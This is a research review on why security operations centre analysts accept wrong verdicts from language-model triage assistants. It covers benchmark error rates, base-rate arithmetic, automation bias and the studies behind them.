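# When security analysts accept wrong verdicts from language-model assistants: causes, evidence and cost

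## Alert triage in a security operations centre and what a wrong verdict is

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for attacks. It receives alerts about possible attacks from detection tools and from employees who report suspicious emails. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. Triage is the first decision on each alert, when an analyst either closes it as harmless or passes it on for investigation. Many SOCs now give their analysts assistants built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. These assistants can explain evidence, investigate an alert and propose a verdict of malicious or benign. Some of those verdicts are wrong, and the harm depends largely on whether the analyst notices.

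### One alert, from detection to closed ticket

Alerts arrive by several routes. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reports what practitioners said prompts their team to act. Alerts from security software on laptops and servers came first, at 86%. Automated alerts from the SIEM, the central system that collects an organisation's logs and searches them for suspicious patterns, followed at 78%, and reports from users came to 77%.

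*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports a fourteen-month study of a university SOC in which two doctoral students on the research team worked regular shifts as first-tier analysts. Suppose a rule fires because a machine on a university network has contacted a suspicious internet address. The analyst first checks outside reputation services for reports that the address is malicious, then searches the SIEM to find which internal machine contacted it around the time of the alert. The SIEM shows only the machine's network address, which is assigned temporarily, so the analyst looks up the lease record to identify the device. A fourth system gives the device's owner.

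Each query depends on the previous answer, and none of these systems connects to the others. Analysts spend much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next and waiting. Deciding whether an alert is an intrusion or a routine event that tripped a rule takes a small fraction of the time. An assistant that gathers the data can therefore save a lot of work, but it also removes the steps in which the analyst would have seen the raw evidence.

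The analyst then closes the ticket with a written report or escalates it. Escalated tickets go to more experienced staff, including second-tier analysts who examine the logs in more depth and specialists who analyse malware, find the root cause of the attack and contain it. Mistaken escalations therefore routinely get a second look. Usually nobody reviews a mistaken closure, so if the alert was a real attack, the SOC gets another chance to catch it only when the attacker triggers a second rule, someone searching old logs finds traces, or the damage becomes visible.

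*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey for the vendor Prophet Security, puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the mean at close to 1,000. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by another vendor, Dropzone AI, in which 55% of alerts were never investigated and only 2% of organisations fully investigated every alert. Both companies sell AI for handling alerts, so their figures are best treated as rough. They still matter for a fair comparison, because many alerts would get no verdict without an assistant.

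### Answering, drafting, closing

The simplest assistant is a chat window. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a firm that monitors other companies' networks, typed into OpenAI's GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. In 31% of the queries, the analysts wanted to understand or write a command, and they typically pasted one in and asked what it did. Another 22% were requests to write or polish text, and 11% concerned code. The analysts asked for a verdict, such as "is it malicious", in only about 4%. Singh and colleagues infer that analysts prefer to get evidence and context from the assistant and make the decision themselves.

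The numbers are weaker evidence for that reading than they seem. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's internal systems, and company policy barred analysts from pasting in confidential data, so the model often lacked the evidence needed for a verdict. The participants were volunteers, and one of them sent about a sixth of the queries. Analysts could also get a verdict without asking for one, because GPT-4's explanations of commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps. The study did not measure whether the answers were right or whether they improved the analysts' decisions.

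A more capable assistant investigates the alert itself and drafts a verdict for the analyst to approve or change. Banstola and colleagues built one called Companion, which runs the same chain of lookups as a first-tier analyst and writes the report. Analysts reused its output in more than 90% of their closing reports, so they found the drafts usable, though the drafts were not necessarily correct. Commercial products work the same way. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the company's agent labels an alert a true or false positive, states its confidence and explains how it reached that verdict.

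Banstola and colleagues argue that because their Companion has read-only access, a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but changes nothing in the SOC's systems. This is true of the software's own actions, but if the draft calls a real attack benign and the analyst signs it, the SOC misses the attack.

Some assistants close alerts without waiting for an analyst. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent starts when an employee reports a suspicious email. It resolves the alert if it classifies the report as a false alarm, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the email as malicious. Microsoft says that more than 90% of reported emails are false alarms in most organisations, so an agent that works as intended resolves most reports without an analyst. The current version also handles cloud alerts and identity alerts, which concern user accounts.

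When an agent can close incidents automatically, an email it wrongly calls malicious still goes to an analyst, who can correct the error, but nobody has to check one it wrongly calls benign. Whether a SOC should allow automatic closing is a policy choice that depends on error rates and costs.

The difference between drafting a verdict and closing an alert is also smaller than the product names suggest. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* describes how the agent's verdict and confidence score can determine later steps in a playbook, a scripted sequence of responses. A SOC could therefore turn a drafted verdict into an automatic action by adding a rule. In an October 2025 note republished by the security company Sangfor, the market research firm Gartner drew the same distinction between vendors that aim to automate whole workflows and those that aim to help existing staff.

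### How common these assistants are

Estimates of AI use in SOCs for 2026 range from 1% to 79%, mostly because they count different things. Crowley's figure of 79% covers any use of AI or machine learning. It includes 36% who have made the tools part of a defined workflow and 43% who use them outside one. Crowley notes that analysts in the second group often have no settled way of validating what the tools produce. Gartner, as reported in Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner Hype Cycle for Security Operations*, puts stand-alone agents that work across a SOC's tools at 1% to 5% of the market, and AI features inside products that SOCs already own at 20% to 50%.

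The most useful figures on agents in general come from a survey by the threat intelligence company Flashpoint, reported in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026). A quarter of security teams actively use agentic AI, 20% are running a closed pilot, 35% are looking at adoption within one to two years and 20% have no plans. These agents also do things other than triage, such as retrieving information and blocking addresses, so the share of SOCs where an agent gives verdicts on alerts is probably somewhat below a quarter. Vendors' own surveys give higher figures. Kelly reports that 39% of Dropzone AI's respondents use AI for autonomous investigations, and Kohgadai reports that 40% of teams run AI in their SOC in some form.

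Practitioners are wary of letting language models decide the verdict. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study with 25 SOC practitioners, found that most value the models for repetitive work such as reporting, but a majority reject them for detection and incident analysis. The products now on sale offer language models for those two tasks.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

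For a detection tool, a false positive is an alert on harmless activity. Google's and Microsoft's agents use the label in this sense, so when one of them marks an alert "false positive", it is giving a benign verdict. When the assistant itself is judged as a classifier, a false positive is a wrong malicious verdict on a harmless alert. An assistant that marks a real attack "false positive" has therefore produced a false negative. Safer terms are "wrong benign verdict", where the assistant calls a real attack harmless, and "wrong malicious verdict", where it calls harmless activity an attack.

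The correct verdict on an alert can be hard to define. A post on Google Cloud's security forum describes an alert on a malicious-looking string that came from a firm hired to test the organisation's defences. The activity took the form of an attack, but the organisation had ordered it. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, distinguish an alert's true label from the label an analyst assigns. More generally, a SOC's records contain the assigned label, and the SOC may never learn the true label of an alert it wrongly closed.

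The assistant's verdict on an alert can be right or wrong, and the analyst can accept or override it. Here "override" means acting on the opposite verdict.

| Truth | Assistant's verdict | Analyst's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious | Accept | Attack caught |
| Attack | Malicious | Override | Missed attack, against correct advice |
| Attack | Benign (wrong) | Accept | Missed attack, on wrong advice |
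| Attack | Benign (wrong) | Override | Assistant's error caught, attack investigated |
| Harmless | Benign | Accept | Alert correctly closed |
| Harmless | Benign | Override | Wasted investigation, against correct advice |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | Accept | Wasted investigation, on wrong advice |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | Override | Assistant's error caught, alert closed |

A SOC can miss an attack by trusting the assistant too much or too little, and a count of missed attacks does not distinguish between the two. Telling them apart requires knowing the assistant's verdict and what the analyst would have concluded alone. If the system automatically closes every alert the assistant judges benign, analysts do not review those verdicts, which amounts to accepting all of them.

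### Base rate, precision and recall

How often each outcome occurs depends on three quantities. The base rate is the share of all alerts that are real attacks. Recall is the share of real attacks that the assistant labels malicious. Precision is the share of its malicious verdicts that are correct.

In an invented example, a SOC receives 1,000 alerts, of which 20 are attacks, a base rate of 2%. The assistant calls 18 of the attacks malicious and 2 benign, so its recall is 90%. It also wrongly calls 49 (5%) of the 980 harmless alerts malicious. Of its 67 malicious verdicts, 18 are correct, a precision of 27%. The assistant is right on 949 of the 1,000 alerts, fewer than the 980 that a tool would get right by calling every alert benign, even though that tool would have a recall of zero.

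In general, with base rate b, recall r and a share f of harmless alerts wrongly called malicious:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

When attacks are rare, the second term of the denominator swamps the first. Ndichu and colleagues call this base-rate problem a fundamental obstacle to alert triage, and they cite a measurement in one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts traced back to true attacks. User-reported email is a much richer stream, with a base rate just under 10% if Microsoft's figure for false alarms is about right. The same invented assistant, with recall at 90% and f at 5%, performs very differently across that range:

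| Base rate | Precision | Wrong verdicts among its benign verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | about 1 in 87 |
| 2% | 27% | about 1 in 470 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | about 1 in 95,000 |

The last column is the relevant one for missed attacks. At a 2% base rate, an analyst who reviews benign verdicts will agree with the assistant hundreds of times for each error to find. Measured error rates for real assistants differ from these invented ones, but the same arithmetic applies to any tool that works on rare events.

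### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead to an error of omission, in which a person misses something because the aid did not flag it. For example, an assistant's summary leaves out a strange login, and the analyst doesn't open the logs, where they would have spotted it. It can also lead to an error of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. For example, the assistant labels a routine software update an attack, and the analyst disconnects the machine from the network without checking the available update schedule.

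Accepting a wrong benign verdict has features of both omission and commission. The analyst misses an attack that the assistant did not flag, which resembles omission. But the analyst also follows the assistant's explicit advice, which is commission by the definition above. Two studies could reasonably classify the same mistake differently, so it is better to compare them by the direction of the wrong verdict.

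Overreliance means accepting an assistant's output when checking it would have been the better choice, so accepting a wrong verdict is not always overreliance. If one benign verdict in 470 is wrong and a proper check takes twenty minutes, finding a single missed attack takes about 157 hours of an analyst's time. Whether checking is the better choice then depends on how much damage the attack would have done.

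## How often language-model assistants reach wrong verdicts, and in which direction

In tests on alerts with known answers, assistants have missed from 3% to 70% of attacks. The share of harmless alerts they call malicious varies even more, from almost none to nine in ten. Much of the variation seems to come from how much evidence the assistant sees and how it is told to treat missing evidence.

### Few missed attacks, many false alarms

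*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested Amazon Web Services' own investigation agent. The researchers replayed 129 patterns from past incidents in purpose-built cloud environments and used a language model to generate variations, which gave 794 cases. The agent missed 14 of the 475 attacks (2.9%) and called 85 of the 319 harmless cases malicious (27%). The paper describes the agent's underlying model only as a frontier model.

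The agent tends to judge cases malicious. This may be deliberate, since the team's main score weights catching attacks nine times as heavily as dismissing false alarms. Begimher and colleagues compare the agent with second-tier analysts, who they say catch 85–90% of attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of harmless alerts. The comparison is rough because the analysts' figures come from general operational data, not from the same cases.

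Attacks make up about 60% of the cases in the test set, far more than in a live queue, and 84% of the agent's malicious verdicts on that set were correct. If attacks made up 2% of cases and the agent's error rates stayed the same, only about 7% of its malicious verdicts would be correct.

The agent's evidence came from CloudTrail, Amazon's log of actions taken in a cloud account, which does not record what programs do inside a machine. False alarms were worst where that mattered most: in cases about malicious files, the agent called 52% of the harmless ones malicious. (The rates by attack type imply about 100 false alarms in total, not 85, so the overall figure is approximate.)

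### The alert alone, and the alert investigated

An assistant that sees only the alert has less evidence for its verdict, and the direction of its errors depends on the model. *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 178 alerts from a lab network, presented one at a time with a short prompt and no other evidence. Of these alerts, 104 were attacks and 74 were harmless. Olmo 3, an open model, missed only 4 attacks but called 67 harmless alerts malicious. DeepSeek-Reasoner missed 46 attacks but wrongly flagged only 8 harmless alerts. GPT-4.5 Preview had the best balance, with 7 missed attacks and 25 false alarms.

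A conventional text classifier, a much simpler program, beat all eight on overall balance. It missed about 11% of attacks and wrongly flagged 14% of harmless alerts. It had the advantage of training on labelled alerts from the same lab.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested how a structured investigation changes models' verdicts. They invented an alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with half an hour of web server logs, covering either an attack or a quiet period. Four models judged each set of logs 100 times, first from the alert and a summary of the network logs, then after the investigation.

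Given only the alert and the summary, no model called the attack malicious in any of the 400 runs. The paper's text describes these verdicts as benign, but its counts show that most were "uncertain". Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5-mini almost always answered "uncertain", Qwen3 called the attack benign in 35 runs, and Gemma 3 did so in all 100. Gemma 3 also called the quiet period benign every time, so an analyst could not use its verdict to tell the two apart.

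In the structured version, the model first chose database queries from a menu and set keywords for searching the text logs. Ordinary code ran the searches. The model then summarised the results and gave a verdict, with the option of one more round. With this structure, each of the four models called the attack malicious in 81 to 100 of its 100 runs. Across all four models, 7 of the 400 runs on the attack ended in a wrong benign verdict, and 2 of the 400 runs on the quiet period ended in a wrong malicious one. GPT-5-mini called the quiet period "uncertain" every time, which would leave the analyst to decide every case.

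The improvement is large, but it comes from a single attack, so the 100 correct runs show consistency on that case and are weak evidence of recall across attacks. The prompts also told the models to look for repeated login failures, and the attack logs contained 286 of them. The models were small and cheap by design. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024, and Qwen3 and Gemma 3 ran on a single consumer graphics card. A stronger model might get more from the summary, but it would still lack any failed logins the summary left out.

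### ALERT-BENCH: when the agent must find the evidence itself

A working analyst has to decide where to look. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a test of that skill called ALERT-BENCH, dating from October 2026. It replays four days of recorded activity through a working SIEM. The agent starts with one alert and must search for everything else. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 (18%) belong to an attack. The team ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, in five common arrangements:

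- **Direct-Prompt** makes up to three searches and gives a verdict. It missed 40% of attack alerts.
- **ReAct** uses each search result to choose the next search. It missed about half.
- **Self-Consistency** runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict. It missed 54%.
- **Self-Refine** criticises and revises its own verdict. It missed about half.
- **Chain-of-Verification** writes and answers checking questions before it revises the verdict. It missed 70%.

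Going by the paper's scores, these agents raised false alarms on only roughly 0.1% to 7% of harmless alerts, so they err in the opposite direction from Amazon's.

Nearly all the attack alerts came from scanning, in which the attacker guesses web addresses or probes a site for known weaknesses, so a 40% miss rate here does not mean that 40% of break-ins would succeed unnoticed. Many SOCs see such scans constantly and may choose not to pursue them. The test is also easier than the miss rates suggest. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of them with no false alarms.

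Tsegai and colleagues then redesigned the investigation. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third decides. The third may close an alert only if the evidence supports a harmless explanation or the search was thorough enough. With the same model and alerts, this version missed 7 of 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and wrongly escalated about 1% of the harmless ones.

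The extra agents probably contributed little to the lower miss rate. On a subset with 54 attack alerts, the first agent working alone missed four, and so did the full set of agents. The instructions and the way the system recorded evidence are more likely causes. The first agent's prompt includes warnings that missing an attack is worse than escalating needlessly, and that an empty search does not prove an alert harmless. The researchers had tuned the prompts on other alerts from the same attack, which may have inflated the result, but on a second recorded attack the system missed only 1 of 20.

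### What newer models change

The table compares the error rates. "Missed" means a benign verdict on an attack, but the rows for Eilertsen and colleagues also show "uncertain" verdicts.

| Study | Model | Evidence | Share of attacks | Attacks missed | Harmless called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues | Eight models from 2024–2025 | Alert only | 58% | 4–44% | 11–91% |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | Four small models | Alert and log summary | 50% | 34%, plus 66% uncertain | 0% |
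| Eilertsen and colleagues | Same four | Structured investigation | 50% | 2%, plus 6% uncertain | 0.5% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, five arrangements | GPT-4.1 | Agent's own searches | 18% | 40–70% | 0.1–7% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, redesign | GPT-4.1 | Agent's own searches | 18% | 3% | 1% |
| Begimher and colleagues | Unnamed | Cloud account logs | 60% | 3% | 27% |

Microsoft's randomised trial assumed an assistant with 80% precision and recall. That recall falls well inside the range in the table.

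Newer models have probably made the exact figures from Rieger and colleagues and Eilertsen and colleagues out of date, and perhaps those for GPT-4.1 too. But the age of the model explains only part of the problem. Rieger and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4.1, which missed 30% of their attacks. Across the two studies, it missed between 3% and 70%, depending on the alerts and on how the researchers set up the work.

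A test of Google's Gemini 4, a current model, also suggests that better models have not solved this problem. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026) used language models to filter about 85 alerts a day. Gemini 4 had a recall of 0.37 and let through 3.3 false alarms a day. When it could investigate with tools, recall rose only to 0.41, while false alarms rose to 9.3 a day. The paper concludes that the filter removes false alarms well but also removes real attacks. The test covered one system and one set of data, and a redesign like that of Tsegai and colleagues might improve the results.

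*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 25 simulated incidents to investigate, with questions to answer from the evidence. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far better than earlier models, particularly on complex tasks, but the best model answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents.

Most of these tests use lab networks or replayed attacks. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) used records of investigations from working SOCs, and reported a false-positive rate of 29.8% for a single prompt and 14.2% for a team of agents. Its main results give no miss rate. *CORTEX* also describes calculating the false-positive rate on alerts predicted to need no action, so it is unclear whether the rate counts false alarms or misses.

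### How missing evidence becomes a benign verdict

For example, the redesigned system missed one attack alert in its second test. An attacker was trying a list of guessed web addresses, each of which appeared in the logs once. One agent searched for the exact address in the alert and found only that alert. The other two agents saw the same evidence and agreed with its verdict, and the system closed the alert. A search for all of the visitor's requests would probably have exposed the pattern.

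The first step is a search that returns nothing. Sometimes the search fails because the server rejects the query or the tool's output is too long for the model. Jajodia and colleagues found that without a step to condense that output, GPT-4o could not finish 11 of the 25 incidents. In other cases the search runs correctly but covers the wrong hour, the wrong machine or a log that does not record the relevant activity.

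The agent then takes the empty result as a sign that no attack took place, when it shows only that one search found no match. None of the five original arrangements in ALERT-BENCH checked whether the agent had searched enough to draw that conclusion. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches retrieved no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. More searching often made the verdicts worse. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when no search came back empty, but 11.9% after two empty results.

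Finally, the agent gives a benign verdict, and either the system closes the alert automatically or an analyst accepts the draft and closes it. The habit of dismissing alerts without retrieving anything is hard to see in overall accuracy, because most of those dismissals are correct. Across the five arrangements, investigations that retrieved nothing led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks.

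These figures are correlations, and attacks that leave few traces may simply be harder to judge. The 211 cases are only about a third of the 602 misses. In the rest, the agent had retrieved some records and still reached the wrong verdict. Chain-of-Verification, which asks the agent to check its own work, changed 157 verdicts at the review stage, correcting 25 wrong verdicts and making 132 correct ones wrong.

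Missing evidence doesn't have to produce a benign verdict. Amazon's agent could not see inside the machines in its malicious-file cases, yet it missed under 4% of those attacks and raised many false alarms instead. GPT-5-mini, given only a log summary, answered "uncertain". A SOC can therefore influence how its assistant handles missing evidence, and with an "uncertain" verdict the analyst at least knows that evidence is missing.

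### Gaps the analyst cannot see in the write-up

An analyst who reads the assistant's report instead of the logs can miss events that the report leaves out. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, by Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, tested whether language models could write the summary that stakeholders, auditors and legal experts receive at the end of an investigation, either alone or by helping an analyst. The experiments involved 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. Omissions are a particular danger in these summaries because nothing in the text points to a missing event, whereas a reader can check an invented one against the logs.

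Amazon's agent left out many relevant facts even when its verdicts were right. Depending on the type of attack, it reported between 18% and 42% of the facts that engineers expected a good investigation to find beyond the alert. The scoring matched reports to expected findings by shared wording, so it may have missed findings that the agent phrased differently. However, the scoring agreed with human markers 91% of the time.

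In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, every event cited in the answers appeared in the material the model received, and on real attacks more than half of the cited events belonged to the attack. An analyst who checked only that the quoted log lines existed would have found nothing wrong. The model's stated confidence was also an unreliable warning. A smaller model, Flash-Lite, wrongly closed 31 attack alerts. A rule that allowed it to close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 90% and its risk score was below 0.9 kept 14 of these alerts open, but the other 17 met both conditions and stayed closed.

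## Why analysts accept a verdict without checking it

An analyst with a drafted verdict can sign it or check it first. A check takes time and usually confirms the draft, so signing without one is not always a mistake. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the verdict is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of the check.

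Suppose, as before, that one benign verdict in 470 is wrong and a proper check takes twenty minutes. If the check exposes 80% of errors, the SOC spends about 196 hours of analysts' time for each attack it catches this way. Checking every benign verdict is therefore worthwhile only if a missed attack does more harm than the loss of those 196 hours. Glancing at the assistant's summary is quicker per alert but can take more time per attack caught, about 313 hours if each glance takes two minutes and exposes 5% of errors.

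The chance of an error also differs from alert to alert. When the five standard arrangements in ALERT-BENCH dismissed an alert without retrieving any records, they were wrong 18% of the time, compared with roughly 11% for all their dismissals. An analyst who can see which verdicts were reached without any records can check those first.

### Reasonable reliance and whose loss counts

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats overreliance as a choice. It proposes that people weigh the effort and benefits of doing a task alone, verifying the AI's answer or simply accepting it. If that is right, people should check more when checking takes less effort, and overreliance is not a fixed flaw of human thinking.

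Whether an analyst was mistaken to accept a wrong verdict depends on how the decision is graded. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes grading by outcome, under which anyone who accepts wrong advice has relied on the AI too much, from grading by strategy, under which they have done so only if they could have expected to do better than the AI. The paper favors grading by strategy because people don't know whether the advice is right when they decide whether to accept it. The checking rule also counts the effort of doing better. An experiment with planted errors can measure how often analysts accept them, but judging whether the analysts should have checked requires the other terms in the rule.

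The rule can also give different answers for the analyst and the organisation. The analyst spends time on the check now and faces a longer queue. The loss from a missed attack falls mostly on the organisation, and the analyst shares in it only if someone later traces the attack back to the closed alert. If that happens for one missed attack in ten, a check in the example above would benefit the analyst only if the blame were as bad as losing 1,960 hours, about a year of work. An analyst can therefore act sensibly in their own interest and still rely on the assistant more than the organisation would want. Analysts may instead check more than the organisation would want if managers punish every missed attack and ignore delays.

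### What practitioners blame

Research on automation bias began with experiments in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task, with or without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was highly but not perfectly reliable, and people who had it did worse at monitoring than people who did not. They missed events when it failed to prompt them, and they followed wrong recommendations even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them. Microsoft's randomised trial later found a similar effect when security analysts received wrong benign verdicts.

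Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) applied this research to SOCs in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, a review that screened 599 articles and kept 48. They advise that tools disclose their track record and their confidence in each recommendation, the two things an analyst would need to estimate p. This advice comes from themes in the literature, so it is not evidence of how analysts respond.

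*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, the study of 25 practitioners in 17 organisations, gives the fullest account of why analysts might skip the check. The researchers presented five risks of language models: invented information, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and overreliance. In almost all the interviews, participants gave overreliance the highest rating, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. They mostly blamed human factors for it. The causes they named were limited expertise, time pressure, fatigue, growing familiarity, a gradual drift towards uncritical acceptance, persuasive explanations and a weaker sense of personal responsibility. A few admitted they did not always verify a model's output.

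These are perceptions, and many concern uses that the participants had only imagined. The researchers counted a theme as experience-based if even one person had encountered it in practice. The paper's reviewers criticised this because it can make a concern look better supported than it is. The researchers also chose the five risks in the ranking, so it can't show how overreliance compares with other risks. But people may underreport their own unchecked approvals, so the few admissions probably understate how common they are.

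### Queue pressure

Analysts in large SOCs process tens of thousands of alerts a day, according to Tsegai and colleagues. Fully checking even 100 alerts, at twenty minutes each, would take 33 hours, more than four eight-hour shifts. Each check also delays other alerts, one of which may be an attack, and the risk from that delay rises as the queue grows.

A field study that didn't involve AI suggests how haste affects judgement. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC 30 minutes to judge six cases from the SOC's own systems and explain their answers. Most said this was too little time. Moosmann and colleagues report that time pressure led analysts to cut their analysis short and fixate on the first indicators they saw.

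A hurried analyst could plausibly fixate on an assistant's verdict if it is the first thing on the screen, but neither the study nor the interviews tested this. To show that queue pressure causes overreliance, researchers would need to give analysts the same wrong verdicts with more and less time to check them.

### Inexperience, and what analysts can explain

Checking also takes skill. An inexperienced analyst may not know which log would contradict the verdict, which lowers d, and may take longer to search that log, which raises c. Some of the 25 practitioners argued that only experts can reliably spot a language model's errors. That is awkward for SOCs because practitioners also commonly believe that the models help junior staff most.

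Experience alone may not be enough. In a study by Moosmann and colleagues, one participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning. The 12 analysts classified 60 of 72 cases correctly (83%) but gave a valid explanation in only 22, which is 31% of all decisions and 37% of the correct ones. (The abstract's figure of 39% appears to leave out correct decisions without an explanation.) In one case, a firewall rule had fired on ordinary work by software developers. Eleven analysts recognised a false alarm, but only one adequately explained why it was false. In another case, a real attack, some explanations just repeated the alert's name or copied the SIEM's output. Analysts also complained that information was missing, though nearly all of it was in the logs or the database of the company's devices.

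The analysts seem to have recognised many alerts by their general look. That can work well on familiar cases, but it leaves them with little to compare an assistant's explanation against. If the assistant offers a plausible, harmless explanation for an alert, an analyst who has no explanation of their own may find it hard to say what is wrong with it.

However, analysts may have understood more than a third of the cases. They had about five minutes for each, and Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some may have known the reason but expressed it badly. The 83% compares with 67% for someone who called every case harmless, because the researchers scored four of the six cases that way. A footnote describes one of those four as a true alarm, so its scoring is doubtful. On the two attacks, analysts wrongly called the activity harmless in 4 of 24 decisions and skipped one. People working alone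 miss attacks too, and deferring to a more accurate assistant can be reasonable.

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, studied less experienced people, master's students with a background in security. Eleven students worked through six sets of security tasks unaided, and another ten could use any language model. The group with models generally did better. On one legitimate email, 88% of them answered correctly, compared with 18% of the unaided group. But on a hard question about defence strategies, several students with a model chose a wrong option.

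Pekaric and colleagues suggest that people who recover well from stress gain more from the models, while others are more prone to overreliance. The correlation between scores on a resilience questionnaire and accuracy was 0.86 in the group that had models and 0.49 in the unaided group. But with groups this small, the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance (a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.14).

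The paper calls itself both an exploratory focus-group study and a controlled experiment. The first description fits better, because the paper does not describe assigning students to groups at random, and the groups differed in average age. Nobody planted wrong advice, so the study cannot show how often students accepted it. Some of the reported numbers also conflict. For example, the paper says the unaided group's accuracy on the emails ranged from 64% to 100%, which excludes its own figure of 18%.

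### Habit after a run of correct verdicts

One manager among the 25 practitioners predicted that analysts would start by reviewing a model's output, find that it worked, and then "skip the review, because it's easier". Over time, the model would end up making decisions that no one had chosen to delegate to it.

Analysts form this habit partly through ordinary learning, since each correct verdict is some evidence that p is low. But errors can be too rare for an analyst to estimate p well from experience. The assistant in the example misses one attack in ten, but an analyst who perfectly checked 200 of its benign verdicts would have about a 65% chance of finding no error.

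Analysts also get a one-sided view of the assistant's errors. Investigation usually exposes a wrong verdict of "malicious", but a wrong verdict of "benign" tends to stay hidden once the analyst accepts it, and the analyst may remember it as correct. One engineer in the interviews argued that overreliance would not matter if models never made errors. While they do, a more accurate assistant gives the analyst less reason to check and fewer reminders that checking is sometimes necessary.

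In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), participants judged a series of simulated alerts with advice from an AI tool that sometimes made mistakes. After a run of correct recommendations, some participants came to accept the tool's advice almost automatically. They decided faster, disagreed less and described their choices as "obvious" or "straightforward". Others lost trust after early errors and kept checking and overriding the tool even when it later performed well. Malamas and Koutras conclude that early experience can lock people into either pattern.

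The paper reports no sample size, effect sizes or statistical tests, so readers cannot tell how large or reliable the difference was. Not all the participants were professional SOC analysts. Malamas and Koutras also state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same behaviour from the tool, yet they compare people who met early errors with people who did not. Perhaps everyone met the errors but only some noticed them. If so, the people who stayed sceptical may have been more careful or more skilled from the start, and the early errors may not have caused their distrust. The study illustrates how habit could work, but it is weak evidence that it does.

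### When explanations help and when they persuade

An explanation can make an answer easier to check or make checking feel unnecessary. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* proposes that explanations reduce overreliance when they make the answer easier to verify. If reading and testing an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task alone, people have no new reason to engage with it. A summary of this research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) likewise finds that explanations help when verifying the AI's output is easy relative to solving the problem, and that they can increase overreliance in other settings. It also cites work on language models in which fluent assistance left people feeling they understood a great deal when they had learned the least.

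Thinking hard about an explanation may not protect people from accepting a wrong verdict, because they can follow an argument closely without checking whether its premises are true. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports an experiment in which people who received only an explanation overrelied significantly more than people who received other kinds of help, including a recommendation. The researchers had expected explanations alone to make people think more, and they used learning as a sign of that effort. But learning had practically no correlation with overreliance (0.008).

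The same problem arises in triage. A benign verdict might come with the sentence "No related activity found." If the analyst can open the search behind it and see the time range and machine it covered, they can quickly spot a wrong range. If they see only the sentence, they have to repeat the search to check it. Links to the cited log lines are quick to check, but d is close to zero if the report omits the relevant lines.

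*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation for AI advice on security alerts. Rajhans, a manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recruited 12 analysts and 12 graduate students. Each judged 16 simulated alerts, four per style. One style showed the AI's confidence as a bar or colour scale, and another gave a written rationale of two or three sentences. A "what if" style described what would change the recommendation, such as an address not being on a list of known threats. A hybrid style showed confidence first and let the participant open a rationale.

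| | Confidence | Written rationale | "What if" | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
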